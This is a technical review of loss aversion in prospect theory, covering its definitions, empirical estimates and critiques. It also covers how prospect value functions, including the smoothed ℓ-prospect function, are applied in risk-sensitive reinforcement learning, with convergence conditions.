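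However, the index needs slopes that are finite and above zero at the reference point, and the power function with exponents below 1 is vertical there on both sides. If the exponents are equal, the ratio of slopes still approaches λ as the amounts shrink, but if they differ, it goes to zero or infinity. Köbberling and Wakker also proposed an exponential curve that avoids this. It values a gain of x at (1 − e^(−ax))/a and a loss of x at −λ(1 − e^(−bx))/b, so the slope ratio at the reference point is always λ. The ℓ-prospect function also has finite slopes there.

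This exponential curve can meet the condition on matched amounts without meeting the one on matched slopes. With λ = 2.25, a = 0.01 and b = 0.02, the person refuses every 50-50 bet to win or lose the same amount. The loss outweighs the gain most at a stake of about 81, where the difference is 35 units of value. At a stake of 300 the difference is only 17, because the loss side has almost flattened out.

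The economist William Neilson proposed stronger conditions, which compare losses with gains of any size. His weak form requires every loss to reduce value by at least as much per unit as any gain increases it. A person who meets it never prefers a fair bet to the status quo, even when the possible gain and loss differ in size. The standard estimates, exponents of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, fail this test. A person with these values who uses true probabilities would accept a fair bet with a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of winning 1 and a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing 1,000, because v flattens so much that losing 1,000 is only 982 times as bad as winning 1 is good. Someone who overweights small probabilities would probably refuse.

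Neilson's strong form requires v to be at least as steep at every loss as at any gain. He claimed that the weak and strong forms are equivalent for S-shaped curves. Vaidanis and Kountouris found a gap in his proof and filled it by adding the condition that the slope for losses never falls below the slope where gains begin. Gains on an S-shaped curve are steepest at that point, so the added condition implies the strong form without the weak one. It also excludes any curve that becomes flat for large losses, including the power and exponential functions that most researchers use.

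Vaidanis and Kountouris also suggest measuring loss aversion by the odds at which a person becomes willing to bet. If v has equal exponents and a λ of 2.25, the person accepts an even-money bet when the odds of winning are better than 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance. These required odds are the same for every stake, but the value the person would lose by taking the bet at a 50% chance of winning grows with the stake. A person can therefore become more averse to larger bets by one measure but not the other. Vaidanis and Kountouris prove that if v is steeper just below the reference point than just above it, required odds that rise with the stake imply that the value lost also rises, but the reverse does not hold. The required odds are more useful to an observer, who can infer them from which bets the person takes.

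The odds can also reflect probability weighting. *What is Loss Aversion?* (Schmidt and Zank, 2005) shows that loss aversion depends only on v in the 1979 version of prospect theory, but on both v and the weighting functions in cumulative prospect theory. With the 1992 estimates, an even chance receives a weight of 0.42 for a gain and 0.45 for a loss. A person with a λ of 2.25 therefore treats the loss in an even bet as 2.43 times as important as the gain, and a model without probability weighting would estimate λ as 2.43.

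This difference also matters for Ert and Erev's 2013 conclusion that loss aversion disappears for small stakes. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* objects that they used the 1979 behavioural definition, which is no longer equivalent to loss aversion in the 1992 theory. Their conclusion may therefore partly reflect differences between gains and losses in probability weighting and diminishing sensitivity.

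### Rabin's calibration argument

Rabin's theorem about refused small bets has three premises:

1. The person maximises expected utility, and utility depends on total wealth.
2. The utility function never steepens as wealth grows.
3. The person would refuse an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth.

Let a be the utility that the person would lose with their last $100. Because they refuse the bet, the next $110 is worth at most a. They would also refuse if they were $110 richer, so the following $110 is worth at most as much as the $100 before it. That $100 is the upper part of a block of $110, and utility never steepens, so it is worth at most ten elevenths of the block. Each block of $110 therefore adds at most ten elevenths as much as the one before. Even an unlimited prize is worth no more than

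a × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 11a

The same reasoning applies in the other direction. The first two losses of $100 cost at least a each, the next two at least 1.1a each, the next two at least 1.21a each, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs at least

2a × (1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641) = 12.2a

Since 12.2a is more than 11a, the person must refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount. Almost nobody would refuse every such bet, which suggests that at least one premise is false. Rabin blamed expected utility over wealth and pointed to loss aversion as a better explanation. With exponents of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25, a person refuses the small bet however rich they are, but accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning anything above about $2,510.

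The main objection is to the third premise. *Rejecting Small Gambles Under Expected Utility* (Palacios-Huerta and Serrano, 2006) argues that refusing the same small bet over a wide range of wealth already implies an implausible degree of risk aversion. On this view, the absurd conclusion is a reason to doubt that people would refuse so consistently, and expected utility theory can survive. Rabin's other calculations partly answer this objection because they assume refusals only over a limited, though still wide, range. Suppose a person whose marginal utility of wealth never increases turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. Expected utility theory then implies that, at $340,000, they would also turn down an even chance of winning $635,670 or losing $4,000.

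People need not be loss-averse even if the three premises cannot all be true. Suppose a person values money linearly but, in an even bet to win $110 or lose $100, gives the better outcome a weight of 0.42 and the worse outcome 0.58. The win then adds about 46 and the loss subtracts 58, so the person refuses the bet without being loss-averse. The theorem is therefore strong evidence against smooth utility of wealth but weaker evidence for a kink in v.

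### How large the effect is

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. The mean was 1.96, with a 95% interval from 1.82 to 2.10. This is lower than the 1992 estimate of 2.25 but close to the popular claim that losses count about twice as much as gains.

Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2024), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, obtained a lower λ of 1.31, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.53. They collected the raw choices from a smaller set of studies and fitted the same kind of model to all of them, instead of averaging published estimates. If v is otherwise linear, a person with a λ of 1.96 needs a prize of $196 to risk $100 on a coin toss, while a person with a λ of 1.31 needs $131. Both would refuse the bet at the stall, but the person with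 the lower λ would accept many moderately favourable bets that the other would refuse, so the value matters to anyone who fixes λ in advance.

Estimates of loss aversion differ between studies partly because the studies define it differently. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss aversion under prospect theory*, measured people's values for gains and losses without assuming a formula for v, then applied several definitions to the same people. Most definitions gave strong evidence of loss aversion, both for the group and for individuals, but the degree varied with the definition. An average of published λ values therefore combines estimates of different quantities.

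Loss aversion also varies with the situation. Emami Namini and Kapoor (2026), in *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?*, studied a competitive industry in which losses can put a firm out of business. They interviewed owners and managers and found coefficients above 1, which indicates loss aversion, for 74% of them and above 3 for 30%. They also analysed thousands of staffing decisions in a retail chain and found that loss aversion was stronger on slow days with smaller management teams and disappeared on busy days. The staffing results are difficult to reconcile with a single fixed λ for each person.

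### Changing the range of amounts

Walasek and Stewart (2015), in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse*, asked people to accept or reject 50–50 gambles between winning one amount and losing another, and varied the ranges of gains and losses. When gains went up to $40 and losses only up to $20, as in some well-known earlier experiments, the estimates showed the usual loss aversion. Loss aversion disappeared when gains and losses had the same range. It reversed, with λ falling below 1, when losses went up to $40 and gains only up to $20.

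Walasek and Stewart tested decision by sampling, a theory in which people judge an amount by its rank among other amounts they have seen. A $15 loss ranks high among losses of up to $20, but a $15 gain ranks low among gains of up to $40. A person who judged amounts this way would appear loss-averse even without a kink in any fixed value function.

André and de Langhe (2021) replied that the groups had seen different bets, so the estimates of λ were not comparable. When they used only the bets all groups had seen, the difference in λ disappeared. Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed with this calculation but pointed out that the groups had still accepted very different shares of those bets. They also found that λ was unreliable in this kind of experiment. Estimates from one random half of a person's choices did not hold for the other half, and a general reluctance to accept bets could look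 the same as loss aversion.

The exchange weakens the claim that loss aversion itself reverses, but the range of amounts still affects which bets people accept, and an IRL observer usually cannot control the range people have experienced. One person's choices to accept or reject bets may also provide too little information to estimate their λ. An observer who fits λ in one environment should therefore test it on choices from another before treating it as a property of the person.

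### Whether losses loom larger at all

In *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2018), David Gal and Derek Rucker argued that losses do not generally weigh more than gains. They attributed much of the standard evidence to inertia, a tendency to leave things as they are. In the mug experiment, for example, people who have just received a mug ask for much more to sell it than others will pay to buy one. Either loss aversion or a reluctance to trade would explain this gap.

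Gal and Rucker changed the question to remove the advantage of doing nothing. They asked owners how much they would pay to keep a mug that would otherwise be taken away. Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* reports that owners valued the mug about as highly as non-owners who could buy one. Another group of researchers later obtained a similar result. This is good evidence that inertia contributes to the original effect, but it is less clear that loss aversion is absent. Owners who hear they will lose the mug may stop thinking of it as theirs, and paying to keep it would then feel like buying it.

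The mug experiment involves no risk, so it is only indirect evidence about v in a model of gambles. Inertia could affect gambles too, since refusing a bet usually means doing nothing. Collins, in *The case against loss aversion*, thinks the evidence from risky bets may be better than the rest, but that the effect depends on the stakes and on whether refusing is the status quo. Lejarraga and Hertwig, in *Three Theories of Choice and Their Psychology of Losses*, conclude that evidence has accumulated against loss aversion as a fundamental regularity. An observer could test for inertia by making the bet the default, so that the person has to act to avoid it. A loss-averse person would still decline, but someone who had refused out of inertia would now let the bet go ahead.

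Other researchers defend a weaker version of loss aversion. In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) found loss aversion overall in five samples totaling 17,720 people, but it was weaker among people who had more education or knew more about the kind of product in question. In Emami Namini and Kapoor's study, by contrast, managers' loss aversion increased with market experience. This may be because knowing a product well makes its price easier to judge, while years in a fragile business teach managers that losses are dangerous. It therefore seems safer to treat λ as varying between people and settings than to assume a universal value of about 2.

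### Loss aversion without risk

Ryan Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested whether these patterns have anything to do with risk. He showed people sets of 100 boxes containing amounts of money. In the "lottery" task, the person received the contents of one box chosen at random. In the "mirror" task, the person received the average of all the boxes. A mirror has no risk, so anyone who understands it and calculates correctly should value it at that average.

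People valued the mirrors much as they valued the lotteries. They behaved as if weighting probabilities when there were none, and as if loss-averse when they could not lose money. Those who showed a pattern strongly in the mirrors also tended to show it in the lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. If he is right, v partly describes errors in valuation, and a simpler presentation of the same gamble might change a person's λ.

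Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed his data and disputed this conclusion. Most participants had made mistakes on comprehension questions about the instructions, and a person who mistakes a mirror for a lottery will value the two alike. Among participants who made no mistakes, the typical value of a mirror was close to the correct average, while their values for lotteries still followed prospect theory.

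The reanalysis is a serious problem for the claim that risk plays little part, because the people who understood both tasks treated them differently. But they were a minority, and they may have been better at arithmetic or more careful than the rest. Complexity could also have caused the misunderstanding, in which case excluding the people who misunderstood removes some of the effect Oprea wanted to measure. Teaching everyone the difference between the tasks before asking for any values would separate these explanations better than either analysis of the existing data.

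## What changes when the function is applied to decisions over time

In a single gamble, v transforms one outcome, but in a sequence of decisions a modeller can apply v to each reward as it arrives, to the total return (the discounted sum of rewards in an episode), or to the temporal-difference error (the surprise at each step). These three models can predict different choices even with the same v and the same parameters. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use exponents of 0.88, a λ of 2.25, true probabilities, a reference point of zero and no discounting.

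### Three places to apply the function

If v acts on each reward, only the first term of the Q-value changes:

Q(s, a) = expected v(reward now) + γ × expected Q-value of the best next action

Applying the value function v to each reward r gives an ordinary decision process with v(r) in place of r. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Shen, Tobia and colleagues, 2014) describes this as a straightforward extension of expected utility theory. The best action depends only on the current state, and standard algorithms can find it. However, the agent values each payment separately. If it can pay a deposit of 100 and get it back at the next step, the payment has a value of −129.5 and the refund a value of 57.5, so the agent refuses the deposit even though it would get all the money back. It also prefers receiving two payments of 50 to receiving one of 100, so its choices depend on how the programmer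 divides time into steps.

If v acts on the total return, the agent maximises the expected value of v(total return). The deposit and the refund cancel before v is applied, so the agent is indifferent. The agent is also indifferent if v acts on the temporal-difference error, because once it has learned to expect the refund, neither payment produces an error.

Applying v to the total return and applying it to the errors give different predictions about repeated bets. Suppose a person is offered 100 even bets, each to win 200 or lose 100, and must take all of them or none. The total has an expected value of 5,000, and the chance of ending with a loss is less than 1 in 2,000. If v is applied to the total return, the person accepts. If v is applied to the errors, each bet is worth −14.6 and the series is worth −1,460, so the person refuses. The person also refuses if v is applied to each reward.

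| Choice | v on each reward | v on the total return | v on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a refundable deposit of 100, or do nothing | Does nothing | Indifferent | Indifferent |
| Take 100 even bets to win 200 or lose 100, or none | None | All 100 | None |
| Lose 50 for sure, or take an even chance of losing 100 | Gambles | Gambles | Loses 50 |

Waldner and colleagues use a fourth arrangement in their simulated games, where players learn ordinary Q-values and apply the prospect function v only when they choose an action. Because v is increasing, it cannot change the order of actions that each have a single known Q-value. It can change the order only if the player is still averaging over something uncertain, such as the opponent's next move.

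### Valuing a gamble by its surprises

Ratliff and Mazumdar apply v to the errors, following Shen and colleagues. Both papers replace the expectation of a random outcome Y with a valuation function that is monotonic and translation invariant. Monotonicity means that a gamble paying at least as much as another in every event receives at least as high a valuation. Translation invariance means that adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the valuation.

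The particular valuation function they use comes from mathematical finance, where it is known as utility-based shortfall:

valuation of Y = the largest z for which E[v(Y − z)] is at least v0

Here E is the expectation and v0 is the acceptance level. A gamble is acceptable if its average value under v reaches v0. The valuation is the most that someone could take away from every outcome and still leave the gamble acceptable. If v is continuous and strictly increasing, the valuation is the only z that solves

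E[v(Y − z)] = v0

With v(x) = x and an acceptance level v0 = 0, z is the expected value. With an exponential v and v0 = 1, z equals the certainty equivalent from expected utility theory. For other choices of v, z differs from the certainty equivalent because the shortfall measures outcomes relative to z, while expected utility measures them relative to a fixed point.

For the bet at the stall, with v0 = 0, the equation is

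0.5 × (110 − z)^0.88 = 0.5 × 2.25 × (z + 100)^0.88

The solution is z = −40.2. A win is 150.2 above z and has a value of 82.3, while a loss is 59.8 below z and has a value of −82.3, so the two cancel on average. The person refuses the bet, as they would if v were applied to the reward. The two models always agree about whether to take a single bet when the alternative is a sure zero, because setting z to zero turns the equation into E[v(Y)] = 0.

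The bet's certainty equivalent is −21.5 if v acts on the reward and −40.2 if it acts on the error. This difference affects the λ that an observer would infer. Suppose the person refuses the bet nine times out of ten and the observer uses the noisy-choice rule with β = 0.1. The refusals imply a λ of 1.85 if v acts on the reward and 1.59 if it acts on the error.

In a decision process, the outcome Y of an action is the reward plus the discounted Q-value of the best next action. The Q-value of the action is the valuation of that Y, so Y − z is the temporal-difference error. An agent that does not know the probabilities can therefore learn its Q-values from experience with the rule

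Q ← Q + α[v(error) − v0]

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the person at the stall starts with a Q-value of 0 for accepting and uses an α of 0.1. A win produces an error of 110, which v turns into 62.6, so the Q-value rises to 6.3. If the next visit brings a loss, the error is −106.3, which v turns into −136.6, and the Q-value falls to −7.4. The ordinary rule would have gone to 11 and then to −0.1. With enough visits and shrinking steps, the Q-value settles at −40.2, provided that the slope of v stays within suitable bounds.

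Ratliff and Mazumdar say they transform the errors because transforming the rewards can lead to poor convergence. This reason is computational, not psychological. Ordinary Q-learning still converges when v is applied to bounded rewards, since v only replaces one set of rewards with another, so any advantage of transforming the errors must be faster convergence.

The agent applies its valuation again at every step, so the value of a gamble also depends on when uncertainty is resolved. Suppose a person wins 100 if two coins both land heads. If the coins land together, the chance of winning is 25% and the gamble is worth 10.2. If they land one after the other, a first head leaves an even chance of 100, which is worth 28.5. The whole gamble is then an even chance of 28.5, which is worth 8.1. The agent values the sequential version less, even though the possible winnings and their probabilities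 are the same. The other two models value both versions equally.

### A loss becomes a disappointment

When v is applied to the errors, a loss is an outcome worse than the agent expected. If an agent loses 100 every time it takes an action, and its Q-value for that action starts at 0, the first error is −100 and v gives −129.5. The Q-value soon reaches −100, after which the same loss produces an error of zero and v gives 0.

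A loss can also occur without a payment. Suppose an employee who expects a bonus of 100 hears that the firm has cancelled it. The reward at that step is zero, but the error is −100. If v is applied to each reward instead of to the error, the cancellation counts only as a missed gain.

Ratliff and Mazumdar's use of "gain" and "loss" does not always match their model. In the 2017 version of their paper, they simulate passengers who either wait or take a ride at the current price. They call positive rewards gains and negative rewards losses because they set the reference point y0 to zero. But their model applies v to errors rather than to each reward, so a ride with a reward of −5 is a gain for a passenger who expected −8.

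The reference point, y0, has almost no effect in this model. With v0 = 0, raising y0 by 10 lowers the valuation of every gamble by 10. The kink in v stays at the same place among the outcomes, and the agent's attitude to risk does not change. The only effect is a constant reduction at each step, which can make the agent prefer shorter episodes. A modeller therefore cannot use y0 to represent a driver's goal of earning 200 today, as they could when modelling a single choice.

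The acceptance level has a larger effect because it moves the kink. Suppose v0 equals v(50), so the agent accepts a gamble only if it is as good as a surprise of +50. Every sure amount is then valued at 50 below its face value. With that 50 added back, an even chance of 100 or nothing is worth 46.3, compared with 28.5 when v0 is zero. Both outcomes are now above the agent's valuation, so loss aversion has no effect and only the slight curve for gains affects the result.

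Ratliff and Mazumdar set y0 and v0 to zero in their experiments and say that each can be recentred there without loss of generality. This is true of y0, apart from the constant. It is true of v0 only if the modeller subtracts v0 from v, but the resulting function is not zero at its kink, so it is no longer a prospect value function.

### Why the reflection effect disappears

With v0 = 0, v averages zero over the agent's errors once its valuations have settled. Every real gamble must therefore have both gains and losses relative to its valuation, so λ affects every valuation.

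For an even chance of 100 or nothing, the equation is

(100 − z)^0.88 = 2.25 × z^0.88

This gives z = 28.5, which is 21.5 below the expected value of 50. An even chance of −100 or nothing is the same gamble with 100 subtracted from both outcomes. By translation invariance, its valuation is 28.5 − 100 = −71.5, which is also 21.5 below its expected value of −50. The agent is equally risk-averse in both cases.

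Kahneman and Tversky's reflection effect therefore cannot occur in this model for 50–50 gambles, whatever the parameters, because the argument depends only on translation invariance. The effect does occur when v acts directly on the outcomes, where the two certainty equivalents are 45.5 and −45.5.

The same argument applies to their experiment in which one group imagined having already received 1,000 and a second group imagined having received 2,000. An agent that applies v to the errors values the first group's even chance of winning 1,000 at 285, compared with 500 for the sure gain. It values the second group's even chance of losing 1,000 at −715, compared with −500 for the sure loss. The agent therefore takes the sure option in both cases, whereas most people in the second group gambled.

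Shen and colleagues write that exponents below 1 make an agent risk-averse for positive errors and risk-seeking for negative ones. This correctly describes the shape of v, but it does not imply that the agent is risk-averse for monetary gains and risk-seeking for monetary losses, as people often are.

### The implied probability weights

An agent that values an even chance of 100 at 28.5 behaves as if it weighted the better outcome by 0.285 instead of 0.5. Shen and colleagues use this idea to compare their model with probability weighting. For two outcomes and equal exponents, the weight has an exact formula.

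Let the better outcome be x1 with probability p, and the worse outcome x2 with probability 1 − p. Let D be the distance between them. The weight w is the position of the valuation between the two outcomes, so that z = x2 + wD. The better outcome then exceeds the valuation by (1 − w)D, and the worse one falls short of it by wD. With y0 = v0 = 0, the equation for z becomes

p × [(1 − w)D]^ζ = λ(1 − p) × [wD]^ζ

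D cancels from both sides. Taking the power 1/ζ and solving for w gives

w(p) = p^(1/ζ) / [p^(1/ζ) + (λ(1 − p))^(1/ζ)]

If the exponents differ, D does not cancel, and the weight depends on the size of the gamble. With three or more outcomes, the valuation also depends on the distances between them, so no function of probability alone describes it. Ratliff and Mazumdar accordingly note in a footnote that the valuation can capture probability warping when there are two events.

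The formula combines the effects of loss aversion and curvature. Loss aversion lowers the weight of the better outcome at every probability. With exponents of 1 and a λ of 2.25, a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 0.31. Curvature from an exponent below 1 lowers the weight of rare outcomes and raises the weight of common ones. With an exponent of 0.88 and a λ of 1, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.034, and a 95% chance gets 0.966. A rare win is a large surprise, and such an exponent shrinks large surprises relative to small ones. An exponent above 1 has the opposite effect.

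People usually overweight small probabilities, so exponents below 1 distort the weights in the wrong direction. With the standard parameters, the agent gives a 5% chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.014. It underweights the better outcome until that outcome's probability exceeds 99.88%, so it is risk-averse in nearly every gamble with two outcomes. Loss aversion can still make it overweight an unlikely bad outcome. For example, it gives a 5% chance of the bad outcome a weight of 0.081.

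Shen and colleagues plot the weights for two prospect-type functions. They report that the first, with exponents of 2 and a λ of 2, overweights small probabilities, underweights large ones, and closely matches the human weighting function for gains. They report that the second, with exponents of 0.5 and a λ of 1.5, does the reverse and corresponds to the human weighting function for losses.

The table compares both functions and the standard parameters with the median answers of the students in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 study. Each entry is the sure amount valued the same as the gamble.

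| Gamble | Expected value | Exponents 0.88, λ 2.25 | Exponents 2, λ 2 | Exponents 0.5, λ 1.5 | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning 100 | 5 | 1.4 | 14.0 | 0.1 | 14 |
| 50% chance of winning 100 | 50 | 28.5 | 41.4 | 30.8 | 36 |
| 95% chance of winning 100 | 95 | 91.9 | 75.5 | 99.4 | 78 |
| 5% chance of losing 100 | −5 | −8.1 | −24.5 | −0.6 | −8 |
| 50% chance of losing 100 | −50 | −71.5 | −58.6 | −69.2 | −42 |
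| 95% chance of losing 100 | −95 | −98.6 | −86.0 | −99.9 | −84 |

The formula confirms the shapes of both curves, and the match for gains is good, but the claim about losses is wrong. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for losses give a 5% chance a weight of 0.11 and a 95% chance a weight of 0.85, the same pattern as for gains. Switching attention from the worse outcome to the better one does not make the claim correct, because overweighting a 5% chance of one outcome means underweighting the 95% chance of the other. The students valued a 5% chance of losing 100 at −8, while the function that supposedly describes losses gives −0.6.

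Shen and colleagues conclude that an S-shaped function of prediction errors reproduces key effects of prospect theory without a separate weighting function. However, the function gives human-like probability weights for gains only when its exponent is above 1, while prospect theory uses exponents below 1. A single exponent therefore cannot match both the curvature and the weighting that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. Using their 1992 exponent of 0.88 in this learning rule makes the agent underweight rare wins. An exponent fitted to errors is not comparable with one fitted to sums of money.

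### When past rewards change the best action

Translation invariance lets the agent ignore what it has already earned when choosing between options. An extra 1,000 adds 1,000 to the valuation of every option and leaves their order unchanged. If v is applied to the total return, the extra 1,000 moves every outcome to a different part of the curve, and the order can change.

This can happen in Lazzati and Metelli's choice between a sure €50 and a gamble for €150 or nothing. Suppose the odds are even and the person needs €50 in total, so that y0 is 50. If the person has earned nothing so far, the sure €50 exactly meets the need and has a value of 0, while the gamble has a value of −6.4, so the person takes the €50. If the person has already earned €1,000, every outcome is a gain. The sure €50 then has a value of 436.5 and the gamble 446.0, so the person gambles.

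The person is in the same state both times, so a policy that assigns one action to each state cannot describe their choices. The other two models predict the same choice however much the person has earned. If v is applied to each reward with a reference point of zero, the gamble is worth €68.2 and the person always takes it. If v is applied to the errors, the gamble is worth €42.7 and the person always takes the sure €50.

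An agent that cares about its total return can do worse if it ignores past rewards. Lazzati and Metelli construct a four-step process in which the best policy that depends only on the current state and step achieves 0.5 less utility than the optimal policy, on a scale from 0 to 4.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that some optimal policy depends only on the current state and the reward collected so far, so the agent does not need to remember everything. With discounting, the agent must also track the accumulated discount because the same payment adds less to the total when it comes later, as *Risk-Sensitive Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2018) explains. A programmer can therefore add these quantities to the state and solve the larger problem with ordinary methods.

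Tracking the total reward an agent has collected can make the problem very large. In a process with ten states and four actions, there may be millions of possible totals by the fifth step. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by rounding. If every reward is between 0 and 1 and is rounded to the nearest hundredth, there are at most 401 possible totals after four steps.

IRL makes this harder because the observer does not know the reward and so cannot calculate how much of it the agent has collected. The observer would have to include the whole sequence of past states and actions in the state. Choosing a different reward function of state and action would not avoid the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no such function can express the standard risk-averse utility functions of total return, including exponential and quadratic utility.

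Applying v to the total return also requires the agent to keep counting from the same starting point. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) calls a problem time-consistent if the original plan remains optimal when the agent solves the problem again later. A person who accepts the 100 bets because of their combined total, but starts counting from zero after each one, will eventually want to stop, because they would refuse a single remaining bet with an even chance of winning 200 or losing 100. Someone who still counts the earlier winnings would usually take that bet.

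Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step process with monetary rewards. The participants knew all the probabilities and gave an action for different combinations of state, step and money collected so far. Ten chose different actions depending on how much they had collected, which neither of the other two models can explain. The sample is small, and asking about each amount separately may have encouraged people to vary their answers. The result supports including past rewards in a model of human choice, but it does not show that v is the right function to apply to the total.

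## The ℓ-prospect function

Ratliff and Mazumdar's agent applies v to its errors, and those errors shrink as it learns. Once the agent has learned an action with a certain outcome, its error is zero, which is also the reference point in their experiments. The original prospect value function is hardest to compute with at exactly this point. For a gain of size x, its slope is

k+ × ζ+ × x^(ζ+ − 1)

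and the slope for losses has the same form. The table gives the slope when k+ is 1.

| Size of gain | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.88 | Exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 50 | 2.7 | 0.0002 |
| 0 | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |

A steep slope makes the learning rule overshoot. Suppose an action always pays the same reward and ends the episode, both exponents are 0.5, both scale parameters are 1, and the learning rate α is fixed at 0.1. If the Q-value is 0.0025 too low, v turns this error into 0.05 and the update adds 0.005, leaving the Q-value 0.0025 too high. The next update moves it back, and it alternates between these two values forever. A smaller α makes the oscillation smaller but doesn't remove it.

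A slope of zero makes learning slow instead. With exponents of 2 and the same α, the agent needs about 900 updates to reduce an error from 0.1 to 0.01, and about 9,000 more to reach 0.001.

Loss aversion alone causes neither problem. If both exponents are 1, the slope is k+ for every gain and k− for every loss, so an observer who fits only λ can use the original function.

### The smoothed formula

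The ℓ-prospect function adds a small positive constant ε to the size of every gain and loss:

v(y) = k+ × (y − y0 + ε)^ζ+ − k+ × ε^ζ+ if y is above y0

v(y) = −k− × (y0 − y + ε)^ζ− + k− × ε^ζ− if y is at or below y0

The ε inside the brackets starts each half of the curve a short distance along the original power curve, past the point where the slope is infinite or zero. The last term in each line cancels the value at that starting point, so v(y0) is still zero and the two halves meet. The other parameters have the same roles as before. As ε approaches zero, the function approaches the original.

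The slope at the reference point is now k+ × ζ+ × ε^(ζ+ − 1) on the gain side. With an exponent of 0.5 and an ε of 0.01, the value Ratliff and Mazumdar used in a 2017 simulation, the slope is 5. In the overshooting example, each update then removes about half of a small error, and the Q-value settles. With exponents of 2, the agent needs about 1,000 updates instead of 9,000 to reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.001.

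Shen and colleagues had already suggested the same shift in an appendix, although Ratliff and Mazumdar present the function as new. Shen and colleagues also suggested replacing the curve near zero with a straight line, and used that method in their own experiment. The straight line changes v only within a narrow band, while the shift changes it slightly everywhere. Ratliff and Mazumdar's contribution was to write the shift with separate parameters for gains and losses and to work out when learning converges with it.

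### Why a finite slope matters

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a number L such that changing the input changes the output by at most L times as much. The square root is not Lipschitz near zero, because moving the input from 0 to 0.0001 raises the output by 0.01, or 100 times as much, and smaller moves give larger ratios. A function is locally Lipschitz if every bounded range of inputs has such an L, even if no single L works for all of them. The "ℓ" in the function's name refers to this property.

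The convergence proof uses an update map T, which updates every Q-value at once with the true probabilities:

(TQ)(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × expected value of [v(error) − v0]

If T leaves a table of Q-values unchanged, the average of v(error) is v0 for every action, so the table contains the shortfall valuations the agent is meant to learn. The proof shows that T brings any two tables closer together. Let d be the largest difference between matching entries of two tables, and let m and L be the smallest and largest slopes of v over the errors that can occur.

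1. For any outcome, the two tables give errors that differ by γ times the difference in the best next Q-value, minus the difference in the current Q-value.
2. Applying v multiplies this difference by some slope ξ between m and L.
3. After the update, the difference between the entries is therefore (1 − αξ) times the old difference, plus αξγ times the difference in the best next Q-value.

Both of these differences are at most d. If αξ is at most 1, neither multiplier is negative, so the new difference is at most (1 − αξ + αξγ) × d. Averaging over the outcomes and using the smallest slope gives the general result, that T shrinks the distance between tables by at least the factor

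1 − α(1 − γ)m

Applying T repeatedly therefore brings every starting table toward the same solution. To keep αξ at or below 1 for every slope, α must be at most 1/L. The table shows this limit for λ = 2.25, where the slope is steepest just below the reference point.

| ε | Largest α, exponents 0.88 | Largest α, exponents 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.089 |
| 0.0001 | 0.17 | 0.0089 |
| 0.000001 | 0.096 | 0.00089 |
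| 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the original function, L is infinite, so α must be zero. The factor is then 1, and no progress is possible. But the limit on α falls slowly when the exponents are 0.88, so the original function should cause much less trouble with typical human parameters than with an exponent of 0.5.

The limit is also stricter than necessary. Ratliff and Mazumdar found that larger values of α often worked and sped up convergence, so their program raised α while the updates were converging and lowered it when they began to diverge.

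The Q-values still exist when the slope is infinite. Shen and colleagues cite a result that revaluing every state with any monotonic, translation-invariant valuation shrinks distances by the factor γ, and this covers the original prospect function. A program that has the transition probabilities, as Ratliff and Mazumdar's does, could solve the shortfall equation directly for each action and repeat, without α or ε. An agent that learns from experience cannot do this because it doesn't have the probabilities. Smoothing is still useful for a program that fits the parameters, because calculating how the Q-values change with them requires the slope of v.

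### A radius for the Q-values

With exponents below 1, the curve becomes almost flat far from the reference point, even after smoothing, so no m above zero works for errors of every size. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore consider only tables whose Q-values are all between −K and K. If every reward is between −M and M, every error is between −M − 2K and M + 2K, because it combines a reward with two Q-values. Their 2017 version used M + K as the bound, which is too small, and the 2020 journal version corrected it.

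The table must also stay within this radius as the program updates it. The condition that guarantees this, and with it a single solution inside the radius, is

max(|v(M) − v0|, |v(−M) − v0|) / (1 − γ) < K × m

where m is the smallest slope over the errors that K allows. If the program starts with every Q-value at zero, the first update changes each one by at most α times the maximum on the left. Each later change is smaller than the one before by at least the factor 1 − α(1 − γ)m. Adding up this series gives a total movement of at most the left side divided by m, and the condition keeps that total below K.

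Some K always satisfies the condition for the ℓ-prospect function. The left side does not depend on K, so a large enough K works if K × m grows without limit. With exponents of 1 or more, the smallest slope, m, is at the reference point and does not change with K, so K × m grows in proportion to K. With an exponent ζ below 1, m falls as K increases, but only about as fast as K^(ζ − 1), so K × m grows like K^ζ.

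Other curves can fail this test. The slope of the exponential function e^(λy) falls faster than K grows, and the 2017 version proves that a suitable K exists only when λ is close enough to zero. Here λ is a risk parameter, not the loss-aversion coefficient.

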